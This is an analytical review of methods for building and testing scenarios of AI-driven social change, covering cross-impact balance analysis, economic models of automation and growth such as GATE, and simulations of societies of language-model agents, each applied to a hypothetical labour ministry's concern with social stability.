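Kilian and colleagues then paired states from different descriptors and averaged their ratings. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. This is a poor way to judge a combination, because a pair can't be more likely than its less likely member. Averaging also doesn't show when two states conflict. In the appendix, "low" capability means that AI barely improves on the systems of the time, which contradicts a fast takeoff to superintelligence. Averaging would give this impossible pair 0.36, more than the 0.30 for low capability with slow progress.

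The consistency check should have removed such pairs, but the paper's example of a removed pair is a state paired with itself. The paper reports that 1,120 pairs remained, but 46 states can form only 981 different pairs across the 14 descriptors. Either some pairs appear more than once or the count is wrong, so it's hard to tell how many contradictions the check found.

In the last step, they sorted the pairs with k-means, an algorithm that divides data points into as many groups as the user requests. It assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until the groups settle. Kilian and colleagues settled on four groups, matched the states to them by their scores, and wrote a narrative for each:

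| Future | What happens | When advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, AI stays weak and widely available, and cyberattacks are the main danger | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Large companies gain power over governments, and technology changes faster than institutions can manage | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many modest AI systems interact across networks, and together they become hard to control | About 2042 to 2062 |
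| Emergence | A secretive programme in a non-Western country achieves a fast takeoff during an arms race | Before 2042 |

Because the algorithm grouped pairs by their ratings, it sorted them largely from low to high. The futures range from the least disruptive, Balancing Act, to the most disruptive, Emergence. This range is close to the "high, medium and low" sets that Wack disliked. But the narratives also differ in cause, such as who develops the technology and how it spreads, and they contain some combinations that a workshop might have missed. In Accelerating Change, for example, safety standards improve despite international tension.

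Accelerating Change is the most useful of the four scenarios for studying social stability because structural risk is its main danger. But none of the 14 descriptors covers employment, public trust or government finances, so none of the 15 million combinations includes the ministry's loop.

### Choosing parameters for a decision

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, uses the governance researcher Matthijs Maas's term "strategic parameters" for descriptors that determine which approaches to governing AI could work. Common examples are the time until transformative AI, the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The right list depends on the decision and on who is making it, because one actor may control a parameter that another cannot. For example, the number of retraining places is uncertain for a company that hopes to hire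 the graduates, but the ministry decides it. The ministry should therefore treat it as a policy to test and leave it out of the scenarios.

Even two parameters show why combinations matter. Convergence Analysis combines three timelines for human-level AI (about five years, about 20 years, or business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, which gives nine scenarios. Someone who considered only the timeline might prefer 20 years to five because society would have longer to prepare. But if AI turned out to be easy to make safe, the same person might prefer to have the benefits sooner.

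Planners who examine each parameter separately cannot find such effects. Convergence Analysis gives the example of Hua and Belfield, who studied how well European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their parameters included the speed of development, the number of leading developers, and whether these were companies or states. The full set formed 486 combinations, too many to assess by hand, so they examined most parameters one at a time. Convergence Analysis estimates that planners can reason through every combination only if there are no more than around four to six parameters.

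*AI Clarity*, a 2024 research agenda, proposes selecting key parameters, combining them into scenarios and testing strategies across those scenarios. It focuses on threats to humanity's survival, especially if transformative AI arrives within about ten years. A ministry could borrow the agenda's parameters for the timeline and the number of developers, but it would have to add its own for trust, jobs and tax revenue.

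### Who makes the judgements

Whichever method planners use, the result depends on who takes part. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes a 2009 workshop at which 13 researchers tried to agree on a roadmap to human-level AI. The participants tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own research, and the group never produced the roadmap its organisers wanted.

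Surveying more people reduces the influence of any one person, but it doesn't correct for assumptions they share. In Kilian and colleagues' survey, people with only basic knowledge gave widely varying ratings, while more experienced respondents gave similar and more moderate ones. Kilian and colleagues attribute this to experience, but it could also mean that people who work in the same small field have absorbed the same assumptions. Convergence Analysis says the four futures can be no more accurate than the expert forecasts behind them. Those forecasts date from 2022, and after several years of rapid progress, a new panel would probably rate the shortest timeline as more likely.

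Intuitive logics has the same weakness, since the team decides together what counts as plausible. Wright and colleagues note that the team usually consists of senior managers from one organisation, so facilitators may bring in outsiders with unconventional views to challenge them. Ritchey keeps top managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate.

One contested judgement can change the set considerably. If only the ministry's economists who expect AI to replace workers did the consistency check, they might reject the pairing of fast adoption with few job losses as inconsistent. That would remove four of the 15 combinations left after the three-way conflict, including every one in which fast adoption goes well. Ritchey wants groups to record the reason for each rejection during the session, which would let the other economists see this decision and reopen it.

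Even a complete record wouldn't show how one state leads to another. The check shows only that benefit cuts and low trust can exist together. Planners need a method such as cross-impact balance if they want to include how strongly the cuts would reduce trust.

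## How can expert judgements about causes be run forward as a simulation?

Cross-impact analysis combines expert judgements about how developments affect one another. Gordon and Hayward introduced the idea in 1968, as Weimer-Jehle recounts in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009). Weimer-Jehle developed a simpler version, cross-impact balance, in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. Experts judge how strongly one state promotes or hinders another, so planners can start from any combination of states and calculate what would change next.

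### The scores and the consistency rule

The experts choose descriptors and their states, then score how each state influences every state of the other descriptors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence. Weimer-Jehle recommends that a state's scores across the states of any one descriptor add up to zero, because whatever makes high trust more likely makes low trust less likely.

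A scenario z contains one state for each descriptor, and zᵢ is the state it contains for descriptor i. The impact score θ of any state l of descriptor j is the sum of the influences on it:

**θⱼ(l) = Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)**, added up over every descriptor i except j

Here Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the experts' score for the influence of state zᵢ on state l. The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor j, the chosen state scores at least as high as each alternative:

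**θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)** for every state l of descriptor j

In an invented example, the labour ministry uses three descriptors (job displacement, the safety net and public trust), each with two states. Its experts think the safety net and trust reinforce each other, because people trust a government that supports them and then vote to fund it. They also think displacement lowers trust slightly. Nothing in the model affects displacement, so the table leaves out the columns for it.

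| Cause | Strong safety net | Weak safety net | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High displacement | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Low displacement | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Strong safety net | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Weak safety net | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| High trust | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| Low trust | −2 | +2 | – | – |

In the combination of high displacement, a strong safety net and high trust, high trust scores −1 + 2 = +1 and low trust scores +1 − 2 = −1, so trust stays high. High trust keeps the safety net strong, because a strong net scores +2 and a weak one scores −2. Both states of displacement score 0, and a tie counts as consistent, so the combination is consistent. Four of the eight combinations pass this test. They pair a strong safety net with high trust or a weak safety net with low trust, and displacement can be high or low in either case.

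Now suppose the experts raise the effect of displacement from ±1 to ±3. With high displacement and a strong safety net, high trust scores −3 + 2 = −1, so trust can't stay high. With low displacement and a weak safety net, high trust scores +3 − 2 = +1, so trust can't stay low. The only consistent scenarios left are low displacement with a strong safety net and high trust, and high displacement with a weak safety net and low trust.

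The two versions imply different policies. At ±1, a country that has lost both its safety net and its citizens' trust stays that way even after displacement falls, so the government has to restore one to recover the other. At ±3, trust recovers once displacement falls, and the safety net follows.

At ±2 the competing scores tie and all four scenarios are consistent, so the result depends on whether the experts write 2 or 3. This is a weakness because, as Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) point out in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, the scores only rank influences, yet the method adds them as if they were measurements. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which scenarios are consistent, but scaling some scores more than others can.

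Unlike eliminating pairs, adding scores can capture the conflict among closed departments, small revenue and maintained support, which no single pair revealed. Suppose that closed departments and small revenue each score +1 for cutting support, while few job losses and large revenue each score −2. Only closed departments combined with small revenue give a positive total and so lead to a cut.

### Updating the states until they settle

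An inconsistent scenario contains at least one state that scores lower than an alternative, given the other states. In a procedure called succession, a computer changes such states to the highest-scoring alternatives, recalculates the scores and repeats these steps until nothing changes or the sequence starts to repeat. In the ±3 version, a country that starts with high displacement, a strong safety net and high trust first moves to low trust. Low trust then weakens the safety net, and after that nothing changes. The end point is called an attractor, and all the combinations that lead to it form its basin of attraction.

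Analysts have to choose how many descriptors change state at each step. Under global succession, every inconsistent descriptor changes at once. Under local succession, only the descriptor with the largest gap between its current score and its best available score changes. Weimer-Jehle shows that such rules all yield the same consistent scenarios but can yield different cycles and basins of attraction.

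In the ministry's ±1 example, the country starts with low displacement, a strong safety net and low trust. Under global succession, low trust weakens the safety net while the strong safety net raises trust, which gives a weak safety net and high trust. Then both reverse, and the country alternates between the two combinations forever. Under local succession, trust has the larger gap (6 against 4), so it rises first and the country settles with a strong safety net and high trust. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) interprets global succession as the policy style of a radical government that tackles everything at once, and local succession as that of a milder one that solves problems one by one.

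A settled state can be a miserable one, since a weak safety net and low trust also sustain each other. To judge social stability, planners need to disturb a settled state and check whether it returns. This table does so for a country with a strong safety net and high trust, using the ±1 scores and local succession:

| Displacement | Shock | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Trust collapses | Trust recovers |
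| Low | Government cuts the safety net | Government restores it |
| High | Trust collapses | The safety net weakens too |
| High | Government cuts the safety net | Trust collapses too |

High displacement alone doesn't cause this country to collapse, but it leaves the country unable to recover from a second shock, such as the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario.

### Eleven settled states for the world

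A team at the Cascade Institute, which studies how global crises interact, has applied the method to the whole world in 2040. Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, describes a matrix of 1,832 scores that connects 11 descriptors, including the type of government, violence, inequality and information technology. The descriptors allow 4,050,000 combinations, of which only 11 are consistent. Homer-Dixon highlights three:

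| Scenario | Main features | Rollout of information technology | Share of combinations that lead to it | Total impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | Illiberal democracies, rival blocs, civil and proxy wars | Unmanaged | 41% | 66 |
| Mad Max | Failed states, economic collapse, widespread violence | Limited | 17% | 103 |
| Hope Attractor | Strong democracies, international rules, low inequality | Managed | 1.3% | 85 |

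The total impact score adds up the support that a scenario's states receive from one another, and Homer-Dixon uses it to measure resilience. Mad Max scores highest of the three, so a collapsed world is very stable in this technical sense, although it is socially unstable.

Self-reinforcing scenarios aren't necessarily probable, because a state that is hard to leave can also be hard to reach. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), an account of an earlier version, calls the consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures because they reinforce themselves, but that isn't enough to make them probable. The shares in the table aren't probabilities either, because they count every starting combination equally, however far-fetched, while the real world starts from only one. Homer-Dixon found a combination that leads to the Hope Attractor only four steps from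 the team's description of the present, which can't be inferred from the 1.3% share. Planners who want probabilities need a different kind of cross-impact analysis, such as the one Roponen and Salo propose in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*.

The shares also vary between versions of the model. In the earlier version, which used global succession, about 10,000 combinations led to the Hope Attractor. In the newer version, which changes one descriptor at a time and rules out impossible jumps between states, 51,733 do. The choice of rule may explain some of this difference. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their own values affect the scores, and they plan to publish the matrix so that others can enter different scores.

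### A language model as the expert panel

The Cascade team did 18 months of preliminary work before it produced the matrix for its earlier version. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, tried to reduce such work to days by having a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play the experts. Their subject was Germany's energy transition to 2050, and the process had four stages:

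1. The model played five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. They agreed on 15 descriptors with three states each, such as low, medium or high public acceptance, which allow 3¹⁵, or 14,348,907, combinations. They scored the influences between them and rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5.
2. A computer carried out 10,000 runs, each of which produced a pathway, a linked series of scenarios at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050. Every run used slightly different scores and random shocks.
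3. The model played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups. They compared four of the pathways and chose one.
4. The model played three modelling experts, who converted the chosen pathway into figures such as emissions and carbon prices.

In the second stage, the computer drew each score at random around the agreed value, with a wider spread for less confident judgements and later years. For the lowest confidence rating, the standard deviation was 1.5 points in 2025 and 2.25 points by 2050. At the 2050 spread, an agreed score of +1 comes out negative in about a third of draws, so the direction of a doubtful influence varies between runs as well as its strength.

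The computer also applied two kinds of shock. Structural shocks changed the scores themselves, to test what would happen if the experts had misjudged the system. Dynamic shocks changed the totals during succession and partly carried over into the next period. A few descriptors, including public acceptance and policy strictness, could also change by chance between periods, with probabilities the panel had set.

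By 2050, most runs had moved towards net-zero emissions. In the chosen pathway, hydrogen plays a limited role, the decisive shift comes in 2035, and policy becomes strict only in 2045. That policy change was one of the chance moves, though readers might naturally look for a political reason for the delay. Chance moves are needed for the runs to show a range of outcomes, but readers can easily mistake them for causes when a single run is told as a story.

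In the selection step, Ross and Ross told the panel to prefer pathways that reached net zero by 2050, so the panel's choice is not evidence that the chosen pathway is more likely than the others. To rank the four pathways, the panel agreed on scores for criteria such as feasibility and equity, each stakeholder weighted the criteria, and the computer averaged the results. Averaging hides conflict between stakeholders. If one cares only about cost and another only about equity, the ranking is the same as if both weighted the two equally.

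Ross and colleagues later found five consistent scenarios in the same matrix: two locked into fossil fuels, two intermediate and one aligned with net zero. A government shown only the chosen pathway would not learn that, according to the same simulated experts, continued dependence on fossil fuels was also self-sustaining.

### How far to trust the runs

*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026), a follow-up study, used the same matrix to compare sources of uncertainty, with 500 runs for each set-up. When the scores grew more uncertain over time and both kinds of shock were active, 14 of the 500 runs (2.8%) ended in high emissions. In the other set-ups, the share stayed at or near zero, so an analyst who trusted the agreed scores would have almost overlooked this outcome. The 2.8% depends on the size of the shocks and on other settings that Ross calls conventional or illustrative,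 so it is not the probability of high emissions in Germany.

Some of the variety among the runs also comes from Ross's decision to allow at most seven changes per period. Ross set this limit because the matrix has one dominant attractor, a successful transition, where most periods would end if succession ran to completion. Many runs therefore stopped before reaching it. The dates are also imprecise. Ross and colleagues note that the steps of succession have no fixed length in calendar time, because nobody asked the experts how long each effect would take. Ross describes the method, when used honestly, as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and rejects its use as a validated prediction.

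Ross and Ross also note that a consistent scenario is not necessarily a coherent story, since its states can each fit the scores and still be hard to justify together. They add that the method doesn't model structural breaks in the system. In the ministry's example, trust supports the safety net because the government depends on taxpayers. If the government came to depend on taxes from AI companies instead, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the score for trust's influence might fall from ±2 to 0. Succession changes the states but not the scores, so it would never produce this break. In the follow-up, Ross lets analysts write a separate matrix for each such world and switch between them during a run, but they have to think of the break first.

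### One model in five roles

Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly. The panel then had to settle on one result for each item and explain it. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words and let anyone check how the panel reached a particular score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop.

The simulated arguments can bring up considerations that a single answer would omit, but it is doubtful that they amount to independent opinions. The same model produced all five experts, and their differences came from the roles in the prompt. Among the ten stakeholders, "Industry" wanted faster grid expansion and "Civil Society" cared more about public acceptance, both of which were predictable from the names.

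Five experts are better than one only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each typically misjudges a score by 1 point and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 0.45 points (1/√5). If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still off by about 0.92 points, so the other four experts add very little. The random draws don't fix this, because they vary each score separately. If the model's scores for the influence of policy are too high throughout the matrix, that influence will be too high in nearly every run.

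Human panels also share assumptions, so a simulated panel should be judged by comparison with them. Ross and Ross do not compare their panel's scores with those of human experts. They suggest a "council-of-AIs" in which different models play the experts. This would probably help somewhat, although models trained on much the same text may make similar mistakes. Until someone makes the comparison with human experts, a simulated panel's scores are best treated as a quick first draft of the matrix, which human experts can correct.

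### Applying the method to AI

Researchers have rarely used cross-impact methods to study advanced AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) encourage AI companies to try cross-impact analysis for catastrophic risks, but they more strongly recommend seven of the nine other techniques they review. They cite Kilian and colleagues' study of AI futures as an application of the method, but that study's survey asked people to rate each state separately, so it produced no causal scores that could be run forward as a simulation.

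The ministry could reuse most of Ross and Ross's procedure, including the confidence ratings, the shocks and the repeated runs. It would need a new matrix, with descriptors such as AI adoption, hiring of beginners, revenue from AI profits, the safety net and trust. Five-year periods would probably be too long for a technology that changes this quickly. The ministry should also drop the filter that Ross and Ross applied before the stakeholders made their choice, which removed pathways in which progress reversed or conditions jumped suddenly without a credible explanation. Those may be the pathways that matter most in a study of social stability.

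Requiring a single agreed score is a bigger problem for AI than for energy, because economists disagree even about the direction of some effects. Suppose half of the ministry's experts score the effect of fast adoption on employment at +2 and the other half at −2. A compromise of 0 would mean that fast adoption has no effect on employment, which none of them believes. The ministry would do better to give each group its own matrix, run both forward and compare the states they settle in.

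## Which simulations of AI-driven social change exist, and how far can they be trusted?

A cross-impact matrix can record the judgement that benefit cuts weaken trust, but it can't show how many people lose their benefits or how long the damage takes to appear. For that, planners need a simulation that calculates in people, euros and years. Such simulations fall into three families:

| Family | What goes in | What the computer works out | What comes out |
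|---|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Starting amounts (stocks) and rules for what adds to them or drains them (flows) | The new amounts at each step, including feedback between them | Curves for totals such as unemployment or debt |
| Agent-based models | Many actors with simple rules, and who can influence whom | Each actor's next action, given what the others have done | Patterns that nobody programmed, such as a riot |
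| Societies of language-model agents | Written profiles, a described situation and a list of permitted actions | A language model's choice for each actor | Similar patterns, plus the actors' messages and stated reasons |

The ministry could use system dynamics to track people who have lost a job to AI and not found another. In its fast case, 180,000 people join this group each year. If a quarter of the group finds work each year, it grows from 180,000 in the first year to 315,000 in the second, and levels off at 720,000, when as many people leave as join. If the cost of supporting them leads the government to cut retraining, and only 15% find work each year, the group levels off at 1.2 million, even though AI eliminates jobs at the same rate.

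This calculation treats everyone in the stock as interchangeable. Agent-based models represent individuals separately, so differences between them can affect the result. Granovetter's example of 100 potential rioters in a square is small enough to work out by hand. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic model, households with only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves end up in a sharply segregated city. Researchers have also modelled protest movements this way.

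In a classic agent-based model, a programmer writes the rules that agents follow. In a simulation with language-model agents, a program instead gives a language model each actor's background and situation, then carries out the action the model selects. These agents can exchange arguments and respond to events nobody wrote a rule for, but it is harder to establish why they acted as they did.

### Growth and wages

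Scenario writers who need figures for growth or wages often take them from economic models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses five scenarios, including a modest boost to output, growth of 30% a year or more, and one in which the economy grows until 2031 and then drops to zero because AI has killed everyone. Its baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can, comes from an earlier economic model.

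The model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs for each. An automation frontier moves up the ranking at a set pace. People can do any task, while machines can do only those the frontier has passed. Tasks complement each other, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

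Wages then depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In the basic set-up, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. The equations imply that workers remain scarcer than machines as long as the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the number of workers. With three units of capital per worker, the limit is 75%. If automation passes 75% before anyone builds more machines, people and machines compete for the same tasks and wages fall to what a machine earns. If investors first raise capital to nine units per worker, the limit rises to 90%. Once machines can do every task, no amount of investment keeps wages above what a machine earns.

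Korinek and Suh model four scenarios. In "business as usual", some tasks always remain too hard to automate, and wages rise indefinitely. In the baseline and aggressive AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years and five years respectively, and wages collapse before then. Growth in the baseline scenario eventually settles at 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but they recover once enough capital has accumulated.

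Wack might have liked the four scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), because wages behave differently in kind across them, not just in degree. But according to the paper, the scenarios differ mainly in one input, the distribution of task complexity. Political choices appear only in extensions of the model. In one, society reserves some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, and wages can keep growing if there are enough of these jobs. In another, slower automation benefits workers, but society gives up a growing share of output.

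### GATE and the speed of automation

Korinek and Suh set the pace of automation themselves. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, the pace depends on investment, through a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and research, which add to the stock of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).
2. More computing power automates more tasks. Beyond a starting threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share, until AI can do everything.
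3. Output depends on the labour tasks that people and AI complete, on physical capital, and on fixed resources such as land.
4. Part of the output goes back into AI.

GATE uses stocks and flows, as system dynamics models do, but an imaginary planner makes the investment decisions instead of investors following rules of thumb. The planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximize an average household's benefit from consumption over all future years. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how automation will progress.

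Tasks that only people can do hold back the rest of the economy. When AI takes over half of all tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them, effective labour under GATE's formula and default setting rises to only 2.9 times its original level if the displaced workers never work again. It rises to 5.8 times if they all move to the remaining tasks. GATE offers only these two extremes, whereas a retraining programme is meant for workers who could move to the remaining tasks with help.

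In Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), automation raises world growth to between two and 20 times its recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They then made the assumptions less favourable in three ways: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and workers cannot change tasks. With all three changes, growth still reached 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

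Epoch AI advises people to use GATE's results only for qualitative insight. The default run gives 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also gives an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. They suggest the world may be investing too little, but admit the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They take some comfort from criticism on both sides, though errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. Sceptics complain that GATE leaves out robots and slow adoption, while some AI researchers think it understates how much AI could speed up its own development.

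GATE's more serious limitation for studying social stability is that it has no wages or prices and only one representative household, so a run can't show who becomes poor as the economy grows richer.

Later work fills part of this gap. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that after AGI, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, while labour's share of GDP approaches zero. A worker's pay could therefore hold steady while workers' share of national income shrinks towards nothing. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, also finds that wages and labour's share can move largely independently. Turchin's stress index uses wages relative to GDP per person, so it would rise in Restrepo's economy even if nobody took a pay cut.

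It is less clear who receives the rest. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes two possible outcomes. If AI remains a tool, AI's share of income rises and then shrinks again, and inequality falls back towards its earlier level. If production no longer needs human thinking, physical capital becomes the bottleneck and its owners receive nearly all income, while the share paid for AI services again falls towards zero. In that case, the tax on AI profits that the ministry's parliament is debating could miss most of this income.

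Economists also have not settled how fast economies could grow. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites recent work by Jones and Davidson. Jones contrasts explosive growth with growth held back by bottlenecks, and Davidson finds that automated AI research would produce explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

### What SocioVerse2 could reproduce

Simulated societies of language-model agents can include conversation, rumour and persuasion, which economic models leave out. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for building such societies. The platform's population service draws on sources including about ten million profiles from X and the Chinese network Xiaohongshu, and can adjust a sample to match census figures. At each step, the agents respond to their surroundings, and their actions change what they face in the next step. None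 of the seven case studies concerns AI's effects on society, so they provide evidence about the method but not about any AI scenario.

The platform did best on textbook examples. The researchers took ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's, and let language models make the agents' decisions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the original model's average result, separate runs of the original models averaged 0.911, and three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900. But Schelling's result is so famous that a language model may have learned the expected outcome.

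Real places were harder to reproduce. For Chicago, the researchers started from the 2010 census, moved 15% of households at random and tested whether the agents would restore the city's segregation. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which is roughly the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be evenly spread. The random moves lowered the index for Black and White residents from 0.835 to 0.716. After 15 steps it had risen only to 0.782, leaving nearly half of the gap. One conventional rule-based model reached 0.839, but it overstated the segregation of Asian and White residents. In a test on part of the city, segregation fell further when the researchers removed race from the prompts, so the recovery depended on telling the agents about race.

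Another case simulated opinion during three American social movements, with 1,000 users in each. Of these, 300 were language-model agents and the rest followed simple rules. Including the language-model agents improved the match with the real trend under every rule the researchers tried. These agents also took the same stance as their real counterparts 90% to 97% of the time. That is less impressive than it looks, because the agents scored only 0.34 to 0.37 on F1, which also penalises missing the rarer stances. If F1 counts the three stances equally, as is common, a program that gave everybody the most popular stance would score just under 0.33.

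In forecasting tests, simulated households tracked consumer confidence in the United States, the European Union and Japan better than 12 statistical methods over 75 months. But those months came before the language model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data may have included accounts of what happened. Only three months of the American test came after the cutoff, and the simulation did better in those months too.

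For an American index of manufacturing activity, 32 months of data came after the cutoff. The simulation's average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming that the index would not change. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 17 of 29 months (58.6%), and market forecasters did so in 15 (51.7%).

The other two cases add little evidence about language-model agents. A simulation of Chinese drug purchasing used agents trained by trial and error rather than language models. In a study of German car sales, the researchers used real market shares to adjust the simulated ones, so the close match between them is not a forecast. Zhang and colleagues also accept that comparing runs with and without a policy shows only a difference inside the simulation, and that claims about the real world need outside evidence.

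### What "evolving" can mean

Developers often describe simulations as evolving, which may mean that the agents or their surroundings change during a run. In the Chicago simulation, each household's move changes the mix of residents in two neighbourhoods and so affects other households' later decisions. In an optional version of GATE, the planner's beliefs change. Suppose the planner initially gives even odds to AI automating all tasks or stalling at 30% of them. The two cases look the same until automation reaches 30%. If it goes further, the planner rules out the stall and makes a new investment plan.

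"Evolving" can also mean that researchers revise the model as evidence arrives. In SocioVerse2, they can change the population, the environment or how agents make decisions, and save each revision as a new version. They also blend each month's simulated consumer confidence with the previous month's official figure. In a separate American test, leaving out this step raised the average error from 1.36 to 2.53 points. This correction helps estimate next month's figure, but it can't be used in a scenario for 2040 because there is no official figure for 2039 yet.

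### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents resemble one another too much. When GPT-4 played a number-choosing game, it favoured the same popular numbers as people but chose the others much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues call this an "average persona". Giving agents varied profiles doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, fewer than half explicitly checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those that did found less variety than among people.

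In Granovetter's crowd, the riot spreads to everyone because people's thresholds for joining in are evenly distributed. If every person instead needed to see 50 others rioting before joining, the average threshold would be almost the same, but nobody would start the riot. A simulation whose people vary too little could therefore miss the unrest that a ministry most wants to anticipate.

The results can also depend on details that researchers consider trivial. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They told agents to act strategically and maximise their own payoff, and presented this instruction as prose, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2,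 changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, over 30 runs per format. With another leading model, it shifted the rate by one point.

Researchers have to vary the format, the model and other design choices, and check whether the conclusion holds, because averaging more runs of GPT-5.2 with a single format would not have revealed the problem. Ye and colleagues want stricter checks for more ambitious claims: modest checks for coming up with ideas, stronger ones for explaining why polarisation occurs, and the strongest for recommending a policy. By this standard, SocioVerse2's consumer confidence and manufacturing forecasts are not ready to guide policy, because they rely on a single run per index.

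Neither group of critics wants to abandon the method. Wu and colleagues point out that some collective patterns can emerge even when agents vary little. In Schelling's model, for example, a city becomes segregated even when all households have the same preference. They think researchers can still draw qualitative conclusions about groups when the agents vary too little to support stronger ones.

Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, argue that a simulation can be useful without predicting anything. Over about 16 months, they worked with a university's emergency team on a simulated graduation ceremony that grew to 13,000 agents. The team used it to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans. Even flawed early versions helped, because they prompted staff to explain things they knew but had never written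 down. The simulation and the emergency plans each led to changes in the other.

This is a good argument for using simulations in planning, but graduations happen every year, so the team could compare the simulated crowd with a real one. Nobody can do that yet for an economy in which AI does most of the work. Before simulating Empty Offices, the ministry could simulate something it can check, such as how a town responded when its largest employer closed.

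### Generating and rating policy scenarios at scale

Language models can also write scenarios and judge them. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write short stories about harm from AI in the media, then rewrite them as if the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applied. The 234 people who rated the stories thought the rules would reduce harm to labour and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security. When given only a broad theme, GPT-4 kept writing about the same few harms. Nine out of ten stories about well-being involved mental harm and none involved physical harm, so the researchers had to give it a list of 50 specific harms.

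In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a language model for most of the rating as well, which let them compare far more policies. They studied three stories each about political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. Members of the public had already proposed remedies, such as teaching digital literacy in schools, and rated how much they wanted them. The researchers estimated the costs themselves.

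For political manipulation alone, the 31 proposed actions can form 2³¹, or more than two billion, combinations. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which works roughly like breeding:

1. It starts with a batch of random combinations.
2. For each one, a language model rewrites the stories as if those actions were in force, and rates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects.
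3. The algorithm gives the combination a score, which is the reduction in harm minus the cost plus public support, each multiplied by a chosen weight.
4. It mixes the better combinations, makes a few random changes and repeats the process until it stops finding improvements.

The weights made a large difference to the size of the recommended policy:

| What the score rewarded | Average number of actions | Fall in severity on a five-point scale |
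|---|---|---|
| Less harm, low cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Less harm and low cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Less harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Eleven actions reduced the severity only slightly more than three did. The extra actions may achieve little, or the language model may write a happier ending whenever it is told that a policy exists. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they measure how harmful a story seems, not what a policy would do. When the score did not include cost, two thirds of the runs recommended at least one action that the experts considered legally or technically unworkable.

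On 18 test stories, the model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for the number of people affected and 0.616 for plausibility, where 1 is a perfect match. These are good results for predicting average opinion. But individual people hardly agreed with one another. In a broader set of 234 stories, their agreement averaged 0.07, where 0 is no better than chance. The researchers found no significant differences by gender, race or age, so the disagreement had some other source. A ministry worried about social stability would need to know about this, because a policy with a good average rating could still divide the public.

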